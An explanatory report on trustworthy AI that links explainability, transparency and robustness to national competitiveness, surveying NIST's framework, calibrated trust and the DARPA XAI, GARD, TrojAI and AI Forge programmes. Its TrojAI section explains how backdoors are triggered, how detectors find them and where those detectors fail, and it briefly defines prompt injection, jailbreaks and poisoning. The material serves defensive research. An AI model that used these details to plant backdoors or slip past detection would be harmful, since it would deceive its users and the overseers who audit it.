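# Explainability, transparency and resistance to attack as conditions for trust in AI, and the case that national competitiveness depends on them

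## What is the argument that links explainable, transparent and secure AI to a country's competitiveness?

"Trustworthy AI" is the usual name for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on. Definitions vary, but most require an understandable account of what a system does, openness from the organisations that build and run it, and some resistance to attack. Several governments treat these properties as a matter of economic and military strategy as well as ethics and safety. They reason that people and institutions will not use AI they do not trust, and that a country that uses AI less than its rivals will become less competitive. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for instance, lists both trust and national competitiveness among its aims.

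In 2021, the bipartisan US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that leaders and operators will reject AI systems that routinely fail to work as designed or behave unpredictably with serious consequences, and that such systems will get neither money from Congress nor support from the public. A Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, extends this reasoning to national competitiveness. It argues that research into the inner workings of AI models would give Americans justified confidence in their systems, that this confidence would widen adoption, and that wider adoption would help the United States keep its technological lead.

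### Four properties and one electricity grid

An AI system in the control room of a national electricity grid might use measurements from power stations, transmission lines and weather services to forecast demand and advise the human operators which generators to start and which lines to switch. The operators could follow the advice or override it, and a bad decision could black out a region. This example is invented, but US officials are planning for similar systems. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards agency NIST, lists predicting and maintaining system stability among the possible uses of AI. The planned guidance will cover energy, among other sectors, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

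*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can get an understandable account of why an AI system produced a particular output. For example, a system that advises power grid operators might recommend starting a gas-fired station at five o'clock and explain that wind output will drop by dusk while a northern line is already close to its limit. An operator can follow that explanation without knowing anything about the data behind the system. Even the vendor's engineers may not know how the model arrives at its forecasts, since a separate program can compose the explanation afterwards. A saboteur with access to a few sensors may still be able to steer the advice. An explanation's *faithfulness* is whether it reports what actually determined the output.

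*Interpretability* concerns the inside of the model. A large neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that automatic training has adjusted, so nobody wrote its rules or can simply read them. The Federation of American Scientists memo compares interpretability research to an MRI scan. Engineers might locate the part of the grid model that tracks the temperature of power lines, and confirm the finding by altering that part and watching the advice change. They could still be unable to tell an operator why the system gave tonight's advice, which depends on thousands of other parts. The public learns nothing if the engineers keep the finding to themselves, and knowing where the model represents line temperature does not stop anyone from forging a temperature reading.

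*Transparency* means disclosing what an AI system learned from, how it did in tests, where its limits lie, what has gone wrong with it, who uses it and for what, and that AI is in use at all. The grid company could disclose all of this about a model that its makers do not understand, and the published test results might show that the model fails under attack. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, similarly notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, although outsiders will struggle to establish whether an opaque one is.

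*Adversarial resilience*, which many sources call adversarial robustness, is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Ordinary robustness is the ability to handle conditions that nobody engineered to cause a failure, such as a heatwave unlike anything in the training data. An attacker could forge a sensor reading, plant false records in the data from which the system learns (*data poisoning*), or hide instructions in a maintenance report that the system reads and then obeys (*prompt injection*). If operators can type questions to the system, an intruder at the keyboard could look for a wording that gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse (a *jailbreak*). A system could withstand all these attacks even if its vendor disclosed nothing and nobody could explain its recommendations.

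A system can therefore have one of these properties without the others, but the properties affect one another. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (2026), a review article, describes how adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, affects the model's explanations. The training can make a model rely more on subtle patterns that people cannot perceive, which makes its explanations less useful. In image recognition it often has the opposite effect, and the parts of a picture that the model weighs most heavily match the outlines of objects more closely.

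Sources define explainability and interpretability differently. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, meaning its mechanisms, and "interpretability" for why, meaning what the output signifies to the user. Researchers who study the insides of models use the terms in nearly the opposite way. The 2026 review treats interpretability as part of explainability.

### Where the properties sit in NIST's list

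NIST's framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST groups explainability with interpretability, and transparency with accountability. Adversarial resilience falls under "secure and resilient". NIST uses resilience to cover any unexpected adverse event, deliberate or not, while security also includes protection against attacks and recovery from them. Ordinary robustness falls under "valid and reliable".

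NIST calls only one of its seven characteristics, "valid and reliable", a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and puts it at the base of its diagram. If the grid system's advice is bad, clear explanations will not make it trustworthy. Transparency comes close to the same status, because NIST also holds that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency. It makes no comparable claim for explainability or security. NIST adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, that they often trade off against each other, and that working on them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

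Other lists group these properties differently. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists six requirements, pairing transparency with explainability, robustness with accuracy, and security with privacy. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network RAi UK, notes that no definition of trustworthiness is universally accepted and that this hinders consistent evaluation. NIST's list may also change, because the agency is revising the framework.

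### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A system's *trustworthiness* is whether it deserves trust, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. *Trust* is the willingness of a person or an institution to depend on the system when its failure could harm them. *Reliance* is the observable act of following the system's output.

The idea that trust involves exposure to harm comes from its most widely used definition, published in 1995 by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman: "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Lee and See quote it in *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, but they prefer to call trust an attitude. They insist on keeping it separate from reliance, because other factors also influence reliance. An operator may trust the grid system but have no time to consult it, or have more confidence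 in their own judgement. Another may think the system is poor but follow it every night because company rules say so. It is therefore unsafe to infer how much people trust AI from how much they use it, or to infer use from surveys of trust.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Explanations and interpretability research supply information about process. Disclosure can supply information about all three through test results, technical descriptions and statements of intended use. Resistance to attack is part of performance, but operators may never observe it because attacks on the grid are infrequent.

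### Calibrated trust

Trust in an automated system should match what the system can do, a condition Lee and See call *calibrated trust*. Trust above that level is overtrust, which leads to misuse. Lee and See recount how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. Trust below that level is distrust, which leads to disuse. They describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. A single piece of advice has four possible outcomes, because it can be right or wrong and the user can accept or reject it.

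| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance: the grid gets good advice and uses it | Misuse: the error goes through, as with the A320 and the *Royal Majesty* |
| **The person overrides it** | Disuse: good advice goes to waste, as in the paper mills | Appropriate reliance: the operator catches the error |

When choosing, however, the operator does not know which column applies, and a general sense of how good the system is will not settle it. Suppose the grid system's advice is right 90 times in 100. An operator who follows all of it does the right thing 90 times. A colleague who has heard the 90 per cent figure follows nine pieces of advice in ten, chosen at random. That colleague can expect to follow good advice 81 times and reject bad advice once, for a total of 82 right decisions, which is worse than following everything.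 The colleague's overall level of trust matches the system's accuracy, but the colleague has no way to tell the ten bad cases from the rest.

Lee and See describe trust as having high *specificity* when it depends on the particular function of a system and the particular moment. An operator might rely on the demand forecasts every day but doubt the switching advice during storms. The RAi UK paper likewise describes trust as contextual and changeable, and holds that people may trust a system in one domain but not another.

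Official bodies have largely adopted this language. The NSCAI asks for "justified confidence", a phrase it takes from an international engineering standard, and observes that people tend both to over-trust and to under-trust machines. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) expressly does not urge the public to broadly trust safety-critical systems that contain machine learning. The serious version of the argument is therefore about well-placed trust, and making people like AI more would not be enough to satisfy it.

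### What "competitiveness" can mean

National competitiveness in AI can mean a country's standing against its rivals in any of at least four areas. These include invention (whose laboratories build the leading systems), domestic adoption (how widely a country's own firms, hospitals and public bodies use AI, wherever it comes from), exports and military use. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) pursues all four, and lists distrust among the reasons for slow adoption.

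A country can do well on one measure of competitiveness and badly on another. Its engineers might build the world's best grid software, only for its own utilities to refuse to install it, while a neighbour with no AI industry imports the software and runs a cheaper grid. These measures also depend on the trust of different people. Domestic adoption depends on local operators and managers, exports depend on foreign buyers who may suspect the vendor's government, and military use depends on commanders who must expect an enemy to attack the system. Invention does not directly require anyone's trust, but trust affects it, mainly when customers or legislators decide whether to keep paying for the research.

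### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Research gives AI systems the properties.** Scientists find ways to explain outputs, to understand models from the inside and to fend off attacks, and vendors build these into products such as the grid system. Transparency fits here a little awkwardly, since it depends at least as much on a company's decision to disclose, or a law that compels it, as on any discovery.
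2. **The properties produce well-placed trust.** Operators come to depend on the system where it deserves it, and stay wary where it does not.
3. **Trust leads to use.** Utilities buy the system, and operators act on its advice instead of working around it.
4. **Use gives the country an advantage.** Power becomes cheaper or steadier than it is elsewhere, or the vendor wins orders abroad. The advantage has to be relative: if every rival's grid improves by the same amount, the country is richer and its standing has not moved.

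The steps describe a chain of causes that starts in the laboratory. People who call trustworthiness a *precondition* of adoption or of national success make a different claim, that without explainability, transparency and security there is no trust, without trust no use, and without use no advantage. Sheh and Stanley come close to this when they write that adopting AI in critical infrastructure "relies on AI systems being worthy of trust". The NSCAI's warning has the same form, but it treats predictable operation as the indispensable condition. Its recommendations include interpretability and explainability as aids that help users judge whether a system is operating as intended. The Federation of American Scientists memo makes a weaker claim, that interpretability research "could" enable wider adoption.

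The evidence needed to test the claim depends on whether explanations merely help adoption or are a precondition for it. If they merely help, utilities should adopt explainable systems more readily than comparable opaque ones, though many could still buy opaque systems. If they are a precondition, no utility should adopt a system without them, and a few clear cases of utilities doing so would refute the claim. Even if explanations are necessary, they may not be enough, because the system might cost too much or give poor advice.

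A precondition can also be legal rather than psychological. If a country forbids its grid operators to install AI systems that cannot explain their recommendations, explainability is necessary for lawful use there, even if every operator would have trusted the systems without it.

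## What have government research programmes set out to build, and what did they report?

Governments were funding research on explainable and attack-resistant AI well before chatbots became popular. Three US programmes have finished, two from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and one from IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. DARPA invested more than $2 billion in AI for national security through a campaign that began in 2018, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. DARPA's next initiative, AI Forward, focused on trustworthiness.

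### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a project that collects the programme's software. The most accurate machine-learning methods were often the hardest to explain. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a neural network. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Their examples of users included an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue and an operator deciding whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

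DARPA backed three technical strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or trains a second network to generate explanations of the first.
- **Interpretable models** replace the neural network with a model whose structure people can follow, such as a list of rules or a map of causes and effects.
- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone. Researchers vary its inputs, watch its outputs and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

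Each team also had to design an explanation interface, the part of the system that the user sees. In DARPA's illustration, an ordinary system labels a picture as a cat with 93 per cent probability. The explainable version adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows the user the feature it relied on. After enough explanations, the user should know when the system tends to succeed or fail.

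Eleven teams built these systems. The team at Charles River Analytics developed a method called CAMEL. The researchers looked inside a trained model for its representations of familiar concepts, then included or removed each concept and recorded how the output changed. They used the results to build a model of cause and effect, which CAMEL turned into a narrative for the user. A separate team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

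Gunning and Aha argued that the only way to judge an explanation was to test whether it helped people. The evaluation plan compared four conditions: the explainable system with its explanations switched off, the same system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. The first two conditions use the same model, so any difference between them should come from the explanations. Comparison with the standard system shows whether users would do as well without an explainable model.

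The plan covered users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether their trust in it was appropriate.

The programme's manager, Turek, presented its results in July 2021 in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. About 12,700 people had taken part in user studies, and they preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were more helpful when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took a lot of effort to interpret could make performance worse.

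The finding about wrong answers matters most for calibrated trust, because a user who spots the AI's errors can override them. But Turek gave no effect sizes, and 10,800 of the participants worked unsupervised on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid for small tasks. Their results may not apply to a grid operator who has years of training and is responsible for a region's power supply.

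Turek also reported that people trusted a self-driving car significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. The advice made the car safer, so at least some of the extra trust was probably justified.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes the final user study of CAMEL. Participants played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of it. They could do better by learning the helper's strengths and weaknesses. The explanations improved their understanding of the helper and their joint performance with it. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, so it is less likely that practice alone produced the gains. They also found that many participants started with badly wrong ideas about the helper,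 which the explanations had to correct.

In another study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists by showing them examples from which an AI had learned to recognise a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the AI's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples had taught them how the AI behaved, but an operator also needs to know whether the AI is right.

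Some of the methods were useful to developers too. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was using the right parts of a picture, and corrected some of its mistakes. On a set of aircraft pictures, accuracy rose from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helped people find signs of sabotage in image classifiers. As of September 2020, people using it did better than the automated detectors then available.

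### GARD and the search for general defences

DARPA's programme on resisting attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019. Most defences until then had been built against particular known attacks, and researchers kept finding new attacks that beat them. GARD's teams were to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, build defences against broad classes of attack, and create a testbed for comparing them.

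In 2021 GARD released several public tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and a set of photographs of printed patches designed to fool object-recognition systems. Outsiders could use these to check a developer's claim that a model was robust, but the tools do not themselves make a model more robust. GARD studied how models behave under attack, so its results do not show whether users place more trust in a more robust model.

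### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on *backdoors*, also called trojans. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can later switch on with a chosen signal, the *trigger*. A backdoored image classifier might read every stop sign correctly except those with a certain sticker, and a backdoored grid model might forecast well until a particular pattern appeared in its sensor readings. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

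IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme examined finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the training data.

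NIST and other evaluators trained large numbers of models and planted backdoors in some of them. The research teams then submitted backdoor detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, systems that learn by trial and error, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

The teams settled on two main ways to find a backdoor. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had other models for comparison. On large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger inversion method for image classifiers, reconstructs a possible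 trigger for each class of image and compares these triggers to decide whether the model contains a backdoor. Trigger inversion needs much more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew.

Both approaches had trouble with false alarms. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts much like a planted backdoor, and detectors often could not distinguish the two. Detectors also tended to fit the details of a particular competition round. Many worked on new model designs but were very sensitive to changes in how the evaluators had trained the models.

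The evaluators also tested whether detectors could find weaker backdoors, whose triggers work only some of the time. Such a backdoor may be enough for an attacker if, for instance, many people use the model. Detectors were scored on a scale where 0.5 means random guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models. For models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05. For large language models, four teams' detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 in the official test, but their scores varied widely on models with weaker backdoors, and the worst fell to roughly random guessing. The size of the drop is uncertain because the evaluators had only 12 suitable models for this second test, but the results do show that a perfect score in one test may be a poor guide to how well a detector handles a slightly different attack.

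TrojAI also produced evidence on whether interpretability helps with security. Evaluators recorded the internal activity of language models on text with and without a trigger, averaged each set, and used the difference between the averages to classify new text. This method, called a *linear probe*, had a median score of 0.993. The average score was 0.998 when the training examples that planted the backdoor placed the attacker's chosen response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The evaluators built the probes from examples of known triggers, which a defender inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have.

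Reconstructed triggers often look like noise, so another group used image-generating AI to turn them into more natural pictures and make them easier for people to recognise. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify the original trigger from eight options. For this group's pictures, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish and 85 per cent a fork, but only 3 per cent recognised an apple, well below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The method had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition.

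Reese and colleagues judge that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs makes the older detection methods impractical. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which excludes the leading systems. It also did not cover AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions with software tools. Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, such as checking where a model came from and monitoring it after deployment.

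TrojAI judged detection methods by their accuracy, and removal methods by whether they disabled the backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues expect standardised security testing to help ensure trust in AI systems, but the programme did not test this on users or buyers.

### America's AI Action Plan

The White House raised similar concerns in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, describing the inner workings of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, as poorly understood. Developers know broadly how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output. The White House argued that this makes the systems hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

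Elsewhere in the plan, the White House identified slow adoption of AI as a bottleneck, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as health care. It named distrust or poor understanding of the technology as one cause, alongside complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. Its proposed remedies include setting national standards for particular industries and creating places to try out AI under relaxed rules. The White House justified interpretability research mainly by the need for predictable AI, and did not present it as the cure for distrust in hospitals or businesses.

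The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, a White House memo on research priorities for the 2027 budget placed AI among the leading areas for federal funding.

### AI Forge

DARPA and the NSF announced the programme that followed, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies public funding on the grounds that companies neglect many problems that matter for national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use.

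DARPA, the NSF and CAISI wrote the research agenda after a workshop in January 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* agenda report lists the participants as eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives. The three bodies also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities will do the research, but the report does not list them among the participants. The agenda therefore mainly reflects what AI developers and government users think they need.

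It contains five challenges on interpretability and five on adversarial robustness, each with a question for researchers to answer.

| Challenge | What researchers are to find out |
|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | |
| Causal interpretability | How can operators use knowledge of a model's internal causes to predict, explain and audit its behaviour? |
| Long-horizon failures | When a system fails only after many interactions, how can investigators find the cause without seeing inside the model? |
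| Automated interpretability | How can software generate verifiable explanations for different users and kinds of data without creating new kinds of failure? |
| Interpretability of agents | How can operators trace an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory? |
| Scientific discovery | How can people verify the scientific results of AI systems that surpass human experts? |
| **Adversarial robustness** | |
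| Compromised training data | How can a system withstand poisoning and backdoors when its developers cannot vouch for all the data? |
| Adaptive adversaries | How can defences hold against attackers who use AI to probe a system repeatedly and learn from its responses? |
| Multi-agent systems | How can a group of agents keep working together properly after an attacker takes over some of them? |
| Continual learning | How can a system that learns constantly from new data resist an attacker who corrupts that data? |
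| Credible benchmarks | Which tests of robustness are reliable enough to support decisions about certification and deployment? |

Many existing methods can show that a feature of the input was associated with an output, but not that it caused the output. In the first interpretability challenge, DARPA therefore wants causal claims that researchers can test, including claims about how a model will behave under stress. The fifth challenge is more about checking a model's work, for example by assembling evidence that other scientists can reproduce, than about explaining the model.

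In its challenge on automation, DARPA notes that experts cannot write every explanation by hand as models multiply, but warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. It therefore wants the explanations checked continuously. XAI's evaluators asked whether explanations helped users, but a user may find an explanation helpful even if it inaccurately describes how the model reached its output.

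DARPA assumes that some attacks on AI systems will succeed. It believes that guaranteeing the integrity of training data collected from across the internet is probably impossible, so it asks for ways to limit the damage that bad data can do. It also firmly holds that the military benefits of continual learning, in which systems adapt in real time, outweigh the risks.

A third area, AI control, covers ways to keep systems within the limits that people set and to intervene when they stray.

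DARPA hopes that its *AI Forge* research will let decision-makers deploy AI with "justified confidence", the phrase the NSCAI used in 2021. The programme page explicitly presents as a hypothesis that work in these areas "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". Testing this would require data on whether agencies and companies adopt AI faster as a result, but DARPA's stated measures of success are new techniques, a lasting partnership between government, universities and companies, and shared tools, standards and benchmarks.

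It is too early to judge AI Forge's results. In August 2026, *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Projects last 12 months, with a budget cap of $1.5 million in the first cycle. That cycle has closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.

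The agenda has already changed in its second cycle, which has nine challenges instead of fifteen, as GovSignals lists them. Interpretability now has two, on predicting failures early and on establishing their causes, and automated explanation no longer has its own challenge. Adversarial robustness also has two, including one on restoring secure operation after a successful attack. A new area, AI assurance, includes the question of how to justify "continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change", which is close to what Lee and See mean by specific trust. CAISI is now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

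DARPA's CLARA programme takes a different approach. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that it will combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions by logical steps that others can check. CLARA's researchers aim to build systems whose conclusions come with a logical explanation from the start, whereas AI Forge's interpretability researchers have to work out what an opaque model is doing.

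### Europe, Britain and China

The main programmes elsewhere also aim to produce methods, engineering tools and safety guarantees, and none of those described here has made measuring users' trust a central goal.

The European Union's public-private partnership on AI, data and robotics says its vision is to boost European competitiveness and to lead the world in trustworthy AI. Success would therefore include European companies building and selling trustworthy AI, and a scientific advance that only foreign companies used would fall short. Adra, the association that represents companies and researchers in the partnership, has published a research agenda for 2025 to 2027.

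France's Confiance.ai programme was more practical. It began in 2021 with a budget of about €45 million and brought research institutes together with manufacturers such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, which wanted to put AI into aircraft, cars and other products that can kill people when they fail. The partners developed methods and software for specifying, testing and documenting these AI systems. They considered the work successful if an engineer could show that a component was fit for use, which could persuade a regulator or a corporate customer even if passengers did not know about it.

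Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. For example, a guarantee might establish that a system's instructions to a power grid will never overload a line, provided the mathematical description of the grid is accurate. Operators could then rely on the system within those limits without an explanation of each decision. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a separate fund, the Alignment Project, for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, including research on interpretability.

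China's National Natural Science Foundation runs a major research plan on explainable and generalisable methods for the next generation of AI. It covers the theory of deep learning, new methods and their use in science. The plan sets a demanding standard, because a method that explains one narrow model well would meet only one of the two goals.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, lists poor explainability among the safety risks inherent in AI models, alongside data poisoning and vulnerability to attack. The framework gives guidance to developers, service providers and users, but does not fund research. It calls on developers to keep improving explainability so that people can understand and predict what AI systems do.

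## Does justified trust in an AI system require explanations, disclosure or resistance to attack?

Most of these research programmes are based on the assumption that people have better grounds for trusting an AI system if they can understand it, inspect it or count on it to withstand attack. Lists of requirements for trustworthy AI, such as that of Kowald and colleagues, are based on it too. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far it is true. User studies and surveys alone cannot settle the question, because people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one.

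*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) draws on work by the researcher Jenna Burrell to explain several reasons a system can be opaque. The system may be too large and complex for anyone to follow, its users may lack technical knowledge, or a company or government may keep it secret. Interpretability research addresses complexity, a well-designed explanation can help users who lack technical knowledge, and disclosure ends secrecy. So even if people can safely depend on a model that nobody understands, that does not justify the vendor in keeping the test results secret.

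### Trust in reasoning and trust in results

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by making the system better or worse and seeing whether people's trust changes too. Power grid operators who trust an AI adviser because its screens look professional will go on trusting it after its forecasts deteriorate, so their trust is unwarranted even if the system happens to be good. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns something particular the system is expected to do, which they call a *contract*. Evidence that the grid system forecasts accurately therefore doesn't show that it can withstand a forged sensor reading.

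Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. Trust based on reasoning, called *intrinsic trust*, requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons and to find that this matches their existing idea of good reasoning. An explanation alone is therefore not enough, because the user must also know the subject well enough to judge it. Someone who knows nothing about electricity can't judge, as a grid engineer can, whether it makes sense for a forecast to depend on temperature, wind and the time of day.

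*Extrinsic trust* comes from test results, performance in use or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. It is warranted only if the conditions of the evaluation resemble those in which the system will later be used. If both kinds of trust can be warranted, neither explainability nor interpretability is strictly necessary.

Explanations can still show where a system is reliable, which an average score cannot. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model does well on certain types of case, people can rely on it for those. An operator who knows only that 90 in 100 pieces of advice are right needs this sort of information. But test results for each type of case could also provide it, as could a confidence score that matched the system's real accuracy.

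### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first perfectly, because then nobody would need the first. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, a user cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of the other 10 per cent. Experiments are needed to determine how faithful such explanations are in practice.

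Rudin also disputes the premise of DARPA's XAI programme that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. DARPA illustrated this in its call for proposals with a chart that, Rudin points out, had no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her counterexample comes from New York City's electricity grid, where she helped to predict equipment failures from repair notes, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. When researchers ran different algorithms on the same data, performance differed by at most 1 per cent. They gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the mistakes this revealed in the data. The most accurate models were simple ones with a few meaningful variables.

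If Rudin is right, a utility that buys an opaque system often takes on a risk and gains nothing. That is a good reason to prefer readable models, but it does not show that trust in an opaque model is never justified. Her claim is strongest for data that fit into a table with meaningful columns. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and she was writing before today's large language models.

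### The case for a record of reliability

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and scientists are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood, but evidence that the drugs work justifies prescribing them. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. Defenders of opaque AI conclude that testing is a better guide than explanation where causes are poorly understood, and that patients will suffer if hospitals reject a more accurate system because nobody can explain it.

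*Computational reliabilism* turns this into a general theory. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán and Jongsma apply it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an AI system's recommended chemotherapy dose if the system is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor does not need to know how the system arrived at the dose.

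Durán and Jongsma describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

- checks of the software against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects a real feature of the problem or a quirk of the model
- the past successes and failures of similar methods
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that explaining an opaque algorithm only moves the problem, because the program that produces the explanation is usually opaque too. The user then needs a reason to believe the explanation, and a reason to believe that reason. This is a serious difficulty for explanations added afterwards, but not for Rudin's proposal, because a short list of rules needs no second program to explain it.

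Computational reliabilism requires more than a good score. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on the scale that TrojAI used for its detectors, where 1.0 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had probably found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that anyone would be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account.

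Durán's evidence for reliability therefore includes how developers collected the data, which experts they consulted and whether others could reproduce the results. Under computational reliabilism, a doctor who uses a reliable system is justified in trusting it even without seeing this evidence. A regulator, however, has to find out which systems are reliable before it can license them. It can do that without seeing inside the model, which weakens the case for interpretability. But somebody has to disclose how developers built and tested the model, so the theory strengthens the case for transparency.

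### When conditions change

A system's track record may not carry over to a new place or time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a cancer-diagnosis system that has correctly learned that tumours are more often dangerous in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra danger disappears, the system may keep overstating the danger, and patients may have unnecessary operations. Véliz and colleagues also doubt the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data.

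Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The mismatch shows that American results were not enough to justify trust elsewhere, though the local doctors, not Watson, may have been wrong.

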